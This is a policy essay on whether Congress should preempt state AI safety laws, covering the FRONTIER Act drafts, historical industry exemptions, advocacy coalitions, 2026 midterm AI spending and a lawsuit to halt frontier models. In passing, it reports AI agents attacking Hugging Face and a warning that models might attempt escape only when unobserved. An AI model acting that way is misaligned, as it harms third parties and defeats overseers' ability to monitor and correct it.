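Federal ceilings on state regulation tend to last. The ban on state regulation of air fares is 48 years old, and the railroad safety law is 56. The federal rules under a ceiling are more likely to weaken than the ceiling itself. AI could end up with a gap like the one in 1926, when states lost their rules on locomotive equipment that no federal rule covered. In July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower version of their June draft. Parshall (2026) points out in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the bill would create a new Commerce Department office to run the system but appropriate no money for it. He also found nothing tying the ban on state rules to the federal duties, so the ban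 could survive even if a court struck the duties down.

Congress would probably renew a three-year moratorium on AI laws because, by the third year, developers would have planned around it, as internet providers did with the tax ban. This prediction deserves only moderate confidence because the tax ban had few organized opponents, while an AI moratorium would have many, including child-safety groups and the states whose laws it suspended. They could end the moratorium by preventing a vote on renewal, as opponents of the 1994 weapons ban did.

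Non-enforcement depends most on who is in office. Trump's appointees dropped the main crypto cases within months, although the FCC's lenient treatment of computer services lasted much longer. For AI, the most likely form of non-enforcement is a federal promise not to bring antitrust cases over safety talks between companies. A new administration could withdraw that promise.

Safety measures that depend on an official's discretion are just as fragile. Parshall compares the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress wrote into law and which has lasted almost sixty years, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which an executive order created in 2022. The government dissolved the cyber board in January 2025, during an investigation. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September has the same weakness.

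Discretion can hurt companies too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026).

Conditional safe harbors have lasted because they benefited potential opponents. Film studios got a way to remove pirated copies, and people living near reactors got a compensation fund. The danger is that meeting the conditions becomes a formality. California's SB 53 is not a safe harbor, but it shows how this could happen. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with it by publishing a bare-bones safety framework written in general terms.

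The July bill also contained a conditional shield from lawsuits for the organizations that would assess developers' precautions. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed assessor for carelessly approving the model that caused it. They could sue only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and an assessor that had followed the rules would not count as having committed it. Victims could still sue the developer. But the threat of lawsuits is one of the few things that would discourage an assessor from approving everything, and the bill would rely almost entirely on federal licensing instead.

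### One developer, three kinds of federal law

Suppose a developer earns $6 billion a year and has spent $12 billion on AI development over the past three years. Illinois's SB 315 will require it to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must see unredacted documents and report whether the company substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini.

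If Congress enacts the July bill's duties in July 2027, the developer would need a federal compliance audit every year, much like the Illinois one. Because of its size, it would also have to hire a licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the Illinois auditor does not do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

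Whether Illinois could still require its own audit depends on a separate clause, and the 2026 proposals included three versions of it. The June draft had a ceiling that ended after three years. The July bill had a ceiling with no stated end date. In November, Trahan turned it into a floor. She published a summary of the new version on November 19, before the full text was ready (Targeted News Service). If only that clause changes, the results are:

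| | Federal floor | Ceiling with no end date | Three-year ceiling, renewed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal audits and assessments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First Illinois audit | 2028 | Never | July 2033 at the earliest |
| New Illinois duties after a near miss in 2029 | Allowed | Barred | Barred until July 2033 |

The July ceiling is less certain than the table suggests. Trahan's office described it as a ban on "new substantive obligations" but listed Illinois's existing law among its targets, so a court might have had to decide whether the audit requirement still applied.

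While the federal system works, the choice of clause matters little to this developer. Illinois accepts compliance with "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, so if federal law sets only a floor, one audit might satisfy both governments. The federal assessments would also probably be more demanding than Illinois's. Bullock notes that SB 315 gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, and that developers pay their own auditors, who may therefore compete for business by being lenient.

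The clause matters if the federal system fails. Under the July bill, the duty to hire an assessor would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the department never licensed any, the six-monthly assessments would never start. Illinois could respond by requiring its auditors to test models directly if the federal rules were a floor, but it would have to wait for Congress if they were a ceiling.

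Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the June draft would not make the federal government "a single point of failure", because state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard too. State enforcement would help if federal lawyers ignored violations, but not if the duty had never taken effect.

The office also said the three-year limit would force Congress to stay engaged. The internet tax ban suggests otherwise. Congress renewed it eight times before making it permanent and never settled how states should tax the internet. States also adapt to a long ban, as Texas did when it wrote the exemption into its own tax code.

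Democratic control of both houses from January 2027 makes a floor more likely to pass than either ceiling, but Trump wants a single federal standard and could veto a floor. The most likely outcome, with moderate confidence, is that Congress will have passed none of the three by January 2028 and the developer will hire its first Illinois auditor.

### The "Section 230 for AI" argument

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made the best-known case against preemption without federal rules in Senate testimony in March 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, he calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that decided who would govern an industry but not how. He argues that it kept courts from working out rules on platform liability case by case and overrode state laws before anyone could test them. By the time the harms were clear, Congress could not agree on a change. He warns that "the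 first meta-law often becomes the last major law" because whoever gains power under it can block later corrections.

Carson gives two explanations for Section 230's breadth, that Congress wrote it too broadly or that the *Zeran* decision misread it, and says both lead to the same lesson. He also thinks Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's own output, because the company that trained the model helped create that output. He has support from the Ninth Circuit, which ruled in 2008 that Section 230 did not protect Roommates.com for questions it had written itself. He still wants Congress to exclude chatbot output explicitly, in case judges extend the law again.

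Carson overstates two points. Section 230 has not stayed the same, since courts have narrowed it and Meta has agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims about its products' design. He also says preemption would remove states' power to apply their tort law to AI, but the 2025 moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology, so most negligence suits would probably have survived.

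When the Supreme Court left interstate railroad freight rates unregulated in 1886, Congress filled the gap within months, but farmers and merchants had long been pressing for a federal law. Without that pressure, a gap can last, as the internet tax ban shows.

Supporters of preemption reply that a company trains one model and releases it everywhere, so it cannot follow one training rule in Illinois and a conflicting one in Texas. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). Obernolte said his bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

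So far the state laws hardly conflict. DLA Piper (2026) sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that their deadlines for reporting serious incidents differ. But a company can meet all of them by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The case for a single rulebook therefore depends mostly on laws that states have not yet passed.

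Bullock makes a better case for federal rules, arguing that serious AI risks may require complicated regulation within a few years, that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers for it, and that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months. This is a reason to enact federal duties soon, but it does not by itself justify stopping states from adding to them.

By the summer of 2026, the sponsors had answered much of Carson's original complaint. *A New Section 230* (Carson, 2025) had argued that a single rulebook made sense only if the federal rules were real, and had listed duties of care, risk assessments, incident reports, transparency and a way to keep dangerous systems offline. The July bill had most of these. It let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a provisional order and 90 on a final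 one, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Parshall describes the whistleblower gap a little differently, saying that employees could have reported incidents to the government but the bill would not have protected them from being fired for it.

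That left the question of how much state law to override. Bullock thinks judges would read the June draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development broadly, because courts have stopped states from getting around similar clauses. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, judges might strike down a state chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model.

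Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it could lock in rules designed for 2026. The July bill narrowed the ceiling to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and preserved laws protecting minors. But it also dropped the three-year limit, which strengthened Bullock's objection about lock-in.

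### How AI differs from the earlier industries

Three states adopted AI safety laws before Congress granted the industry any exemption, whereas in the 1990s few states had internet rules they would want to defend. The state AI laws make a moratorium without federal rules harder to pass, and a federal law that replaces them more likely. Bullock notes that parts of the June draft copied California's law almost word for word. But some early state laws, such as Vermont's on food labels, do not survive. States can also preempt local rules. Illinois made frontier AI regulation an exclusive state power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so Chicago cannot add its own duties.

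The leaders of AI companies also warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, which railroad managers and Uber did not do when they asked for relief. These warnings make it harder to argue that the companies should have no duties, and injured people could cite them as evidence that a company foresaw the danger. They can also support a request for special protection, as the nuclear industry's warnings did in 1957. Overall, the warnings make an unconditional shield less likely and make more likely a nuclear-style bargain that caps liability in exchange for licensing and a fund.

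Officials in both parties opposed liability relief in 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent refused it, and Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Republican proposal would place a duty of care on developers, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. This opposition makes a federal liability shield unlikely in the next two years. It is much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because the SEC refused crypto companies relief for a decade, and they then won it within weeks of a change of administration.

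The lack of a regular count of victims, however, would help an AI exemption last. The ICC's annual figures on dead and injured railroad workers helped pass the 1893 safety law. A frontier model might injure nobody for years and then kill thousands, so advocates would have no rising total to show Congress. Safety duties would also be easier to neglect in quiet years. This applies mainly to catastrophic risk, since chatbots that harm children produce individual victims whose families can testify, as the social media cases did.

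Near misses may partly fill the gap. The July bill came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

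Regular incident reports could have a steadier effect than one alarming story. The July bill would have required developers to report stolen model weights, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model, even if nobody was hurt. Those reports could give AI something like the ICC's annual tables, but would be harder to interpret. A fall in railroad deaths meant that fewer workers had died, whereas Parshall warns that a fall in reported escapes could mean either that models had stopped trying to escape or that they had learned to try only when nobody was watching.

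## When public-interest advocates had leverage

Incident reports help only if somebody outside the companies reads them and presses officials to act. That work falls mostly to public-interest advocates, groups that seek rules on behalf of consumers, workers, victims or the general public. They usually start at a disadvantage to the industry they want regulated.

### Why advocates start behind

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an exemption costs ten million people $5 each and saves five companies $10 million each. Each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but almost nobody will spend a day fighting over $5, especially when they will get it back anyway if others win. Olson thought large groups would seldom organize unless they could compel members to contribute or offer them something extra for joining, as unions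 do.

His theory doesn't account for people like Lorenzo Coffin, the Iowa farmer who campaigned for safer railroad equipment. A determined individual can do the organizing for everyone else, and so can a nonprofit with a rich donor, though the donor may influence what the group fights for.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper added public attention to the explanation by comparing disputes over corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters were watching, because they knew the subject better than legislators did and legislators gained little by opposing them. Managers lost much of this advantage once voters took notice. The 1995 House debate on what became Section 230 was an example of quiet politics, since nobody spoke against the amendment.

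Public attention may not be enough for advocates to win when a company has millions of satisfied customers. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that politicians hesitate to hurt a service that voters use every day, so customers can become a company's allies, as Uber's New York customers did in 2015. They thought this loyalty weakens when people think as citizens and not only as consumers, for example after a scandal.

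AI companies have millions of users too, but much of the public anger concerns data centers. A September 2026 CNN poll found that more than 75 percent of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). People who use a chatbot every day can still oppose a data center nearby, because the chatbot will work just as well if the company builds it elsewhere. Uber's customers, by contrast, lost their rides if their city blocked Uber.

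### Where leverage came from

Exemptions are easiest to stop before they pass. Safety groups needed only a few senators to stop the 2017 driverless-car bill after the House had passed it, and Congress still has not enacted such a law.

Must-pass bills have usually helped industries, as they did with the internet tax ban, but they can help advocates when the vote is close. The 2025 budget bill, the president's main legislation, included a moratorium on state AI laws and passed the House by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it and later said she hadn't known about the moratorium. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, she then announced that she would vote no if the bill came back to the House with the moratorium intact. If nobody else changed sides, her vote would have defeated the bill.

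Advocates who lose in Washington can sometimes win in a state capital. In 2018, after broadband companies had defeated federal network neutrality rules, California passed its own, and a federal appeals court let them stand in 2022. California also passed a data privacy law in 2018, despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the network neutrality law, told Obsolete that the companies asking for federal rules were also making them impossible to pass. But the federal government can overrule a state, and a state can overrule a city, as Texas did when it overrode the fingerprint rule that Austin's voters had supported.

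Lawsuits can expose documents that a company would not otherwise publish. In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that, according to sealed records from the sexual-assault cases against Uber, the company had received a report of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes between 2017 and 2022. Uber's published safety reports had covered only the most serious categories. Uber responded that most of the complaints concerned less serious conduct, such as comments on someone's appearance. Plaintiffs can usually demand such records only if their case survives the first motions to dismiss, so a strong liability shield keeps information from the public as well as compensation from victims.

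Published injury counts helped railroad workers win a safety law. But someone has to require such counts first, and the 2026 driverless-car bill would have reduced crash reporting.

An allied industry brings money and a direct stake in the result, which Olson's large groups lack. Physical shops kept up pressure over online sales tax for years before South Dakota won in the Supreme Court, and insurers helped close the gap in Uber's accident coverage. Such allies stop when they have what they want, as the insurers did when they didn't help Uber's drivers with their pay.

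### Before and after a grant

Suppose a bill must get past a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with an even chance at each stage. Advocates who oppose an exemption will block it fifteen times in sixteen. If it becomes law, they need a repeal to get through the same four stages, and at the same odds they will succeed only once in sixteen.

The real odds are less lopsided because the stages are linked. A party that controls Congress and the White House can clear all four, and leaders can skip some of them by putting an exemption into a larger bill. Advocates can also go to court after an exemption is granted. But the same basic imbalance appears in the earlier cases. Injured railroad workers, for example, waited 66 years for Congress to abolish the fellow-servant rule.

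Before an exemption is granted, advocates mostly have the power to block it. Stopping a moratorium on state laws leaves those laws in place but does not create a federal safety duty. Advocates who want one have to get through the four stages themselves.

### The coalition that beat preemption twice

The 2025 moratorium nearly passed quietly. House Republicans had added it to the budget bill with little public discussion, and the Senate parliamentarian, who decides which provisions belong in such a bill, surprised the moratorium's opponents by allowing it. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide lobbying against it for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete he had never seen such a ruling.

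State officials made the best arguments against the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that it would cancel laws against AI-generated explicit images, deceptive deepfakes and rent-setting software. Dozens of Republican governors and attorneys general opposed it, including Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who pointed to child-safety laws he had signed. The consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the moratorium would probably override, so members of Congress could see what their own states would lose.

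Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, organized more than 140 civil society groups. Child-safety groups lobbied too, and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, objected on behalf of workers. On the right, the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm also objected, some because they distrusted large technology companies and others because they wanted states to keep their powers.

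Senator Cruz's broadband condition could have split this coalition. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from the main federal broadband program, but Montana's share equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's only 0.3 percent. A state that accepted any of the new money would have risked its whole share by enforcing its AI laws. The offer was therefore most tempting to small, mostly Republican states, yet their officials were among the loudest opponents.

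With every Democrat opposed, four Republican senators were enough to remove the moratorium. Before Marsha Blackburn made her short-lived deal with Cruz, she, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter against the moratorium, and two others had expressed concern. The collapse of that deal led to the 99 to 1 vote, but the opponents may have had enough votes anyway. The industry's tactics also helped them. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the largest technology companies feared a blanket ban would look greedy, and that the push had come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That account may be partly self-serving, because a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was also promoting the moratorium.

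The second attempt, that fall, failed even with Trump's endorsement. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the annual defense bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes an alliance, from Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders, united by opposition to a blanket ban without a strong federal standard. It predicted that the industry would have to concede far more next time. The June 2026 draft, which paired a three-year ban with federal duties, fit that prediction.

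The coalition's members agreed only on what they wanted to stop. When the June draft offered federal duties in exchange for state powers, safety groups no longer had a simple proposal to reject. Their reactions ranged from firm opposition to praise for parts of the draft.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI investors funded super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts, as the crypto industry had done with Fairshake. This time safety advocates had super PACs too, and they spent more. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups favoring stronger rules spent $44.4 million and industry-funded groups $27.9 million, for a total of $72.3 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker with a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

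| Network | Main backers | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for light rules and one federal law overriding the states | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First, for binding safety rules | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit; Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers | Its main Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
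| Guardrails Alliance, against candidates friendly to the industry | AI company employees, the teachers' union AFT, the professors' association AAUP | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together, with similar aims | Democratic Party donors | All six of its targets lost |

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He finished second to Micah Lasher, even though Public First had supported him with about $15 million. The industry's money may have helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

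After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a general-election race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

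Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have perfect records, but the national swing toward Democrats could explain most of their wins. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their eleven wins involved ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The swing cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat. Public First's results also followed party lines. It backed candidates from both parties to keep safety bipartisan, and most of the Republicans lost.

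The industry's high win rates can be just as misleading. Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. A member of Congress who remembers Brown's defeat in 2024 now has a reason to fear these groups less.

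Advocates probably gained more from the attention than from the money. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep using this message. Most of the ads tied the industry to living costs or corruption. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though larger shares named other issues, such as the cost of living.

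Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. At least for now, that takes AI out of what Culpepper calls quiet politics, in which the public pays little attention and business usually wins. But hardly anyone voted on whether a federal safety law should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws, and Culpepper's theory suggests that companies will still have the advantage on details like that.

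### EPIC's objections and the November lawsuit

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has opposed each attempt by the Trump administration to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists EPIC's responses. Days after the December 2025 executive order, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC also criticized the White House framework the day it came out in March.

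In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. These were statements, an op-ed and formal comments, not lawsuits, so none of them required a judge to rule on EPIC's argument.

Colorado gave up much of its 2024 AI act before any court had ruled on it. The Justice Department and xAI had both sued over the act, and the legislature then rewrote it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original.

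On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They cited cyberattacks by AI systems and warnings from the companies' own executives, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

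The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint names five such practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and trying to build superintelligence. The law is useful to advocates because a court can order a company to stop a practice even if no plaintiff has been physically injured. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending its resources to counter the practice.

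The plaintiffs are still unlikely to get the order they want. A judge would have to halt much of an industry on the basis of a broadly worded statute, even though legislators have considered the same companies and chosen disclosure and audits instead. A smaller success is more plausible. If part of the case survives the companies' first motions, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about the risks, which could influence Congress whatever the court finally decides. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response.

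The suit also shows a division among advocates. Some safety advocates want the companies to stop advancing, while others want the developers they consider most responsible to stay ahead. Anthropic, a defendant, gave $40 million to the nonprofit linked to Public First but barred the use of its donations for elections. Like the industries that helped advocates in earlier cases, Anthropic is a useful ally but will not finance an effort to shut itself down.

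### Whether to trade preemption for duties

Advocates must now decide whether to accept some federal override of state laws in return for duties that the government can enforce. The answer depends mainly on whether they will have more or less leverage later.

The best argument for a deal is that state laws can't do what is most needed. None of the three state safety laws lets a state stop the release of a dangerous model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary do so for limited periods. Trump will be president until January 2029 and could veto a floor. If dangerous capabilities arrive before then, two years without federal powers could do far more harm than an imperfect ceiling. Public anger may also fade, or stay focused on data centers while interest in safety law declines. Colorado's retreat shows that state laws may weaken while advocates wait.

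Congress can also strengthen a weak federal law, as it did with the 1887 railroad act, though that took 19 years. But states had already lost control of interstate rates before the act passed, so farmers and merchants did not have to give up stronger state rules to get it. Advocates today would be giving up such rules if they accepted a federal law that limits what states can require.

The best argument for holding out is that it has worked. In May 2025 the industry's allies offered a ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal duties, and by November 2026 Trahan was proposing to let stricter state laws stand. The July bill dropped the June draft's time limit, but the overall trend favored the states. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill with narrower preemption in the first few months of 2027. He also thinks companies will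 soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

His forecast depends on Trump's signature. On Hashim's early count, Democrats could have 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. If Trump refuses to sign, advocates who hold out would have to rely on the states for two more years.

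Even so, advocates seem better off holding out against a broad or permanent ceiling in early 2027. Three state safety laws will be in force, and advocates lose little by waiting a few months to learn whether a floor can pass. The case for a deal will be much stronger if Trump vetoes a floor or if a serious incident shows that the federal government needs emergency powers quickly.

One possible compromise would override state law only where a matching federal duty is in force. A state could then act again if Congress failed to fund the federal program or a court struck it down. A company that mainly wants one set of rules could accept this, because it would face a single standard on each subject as long as the federal system worked.
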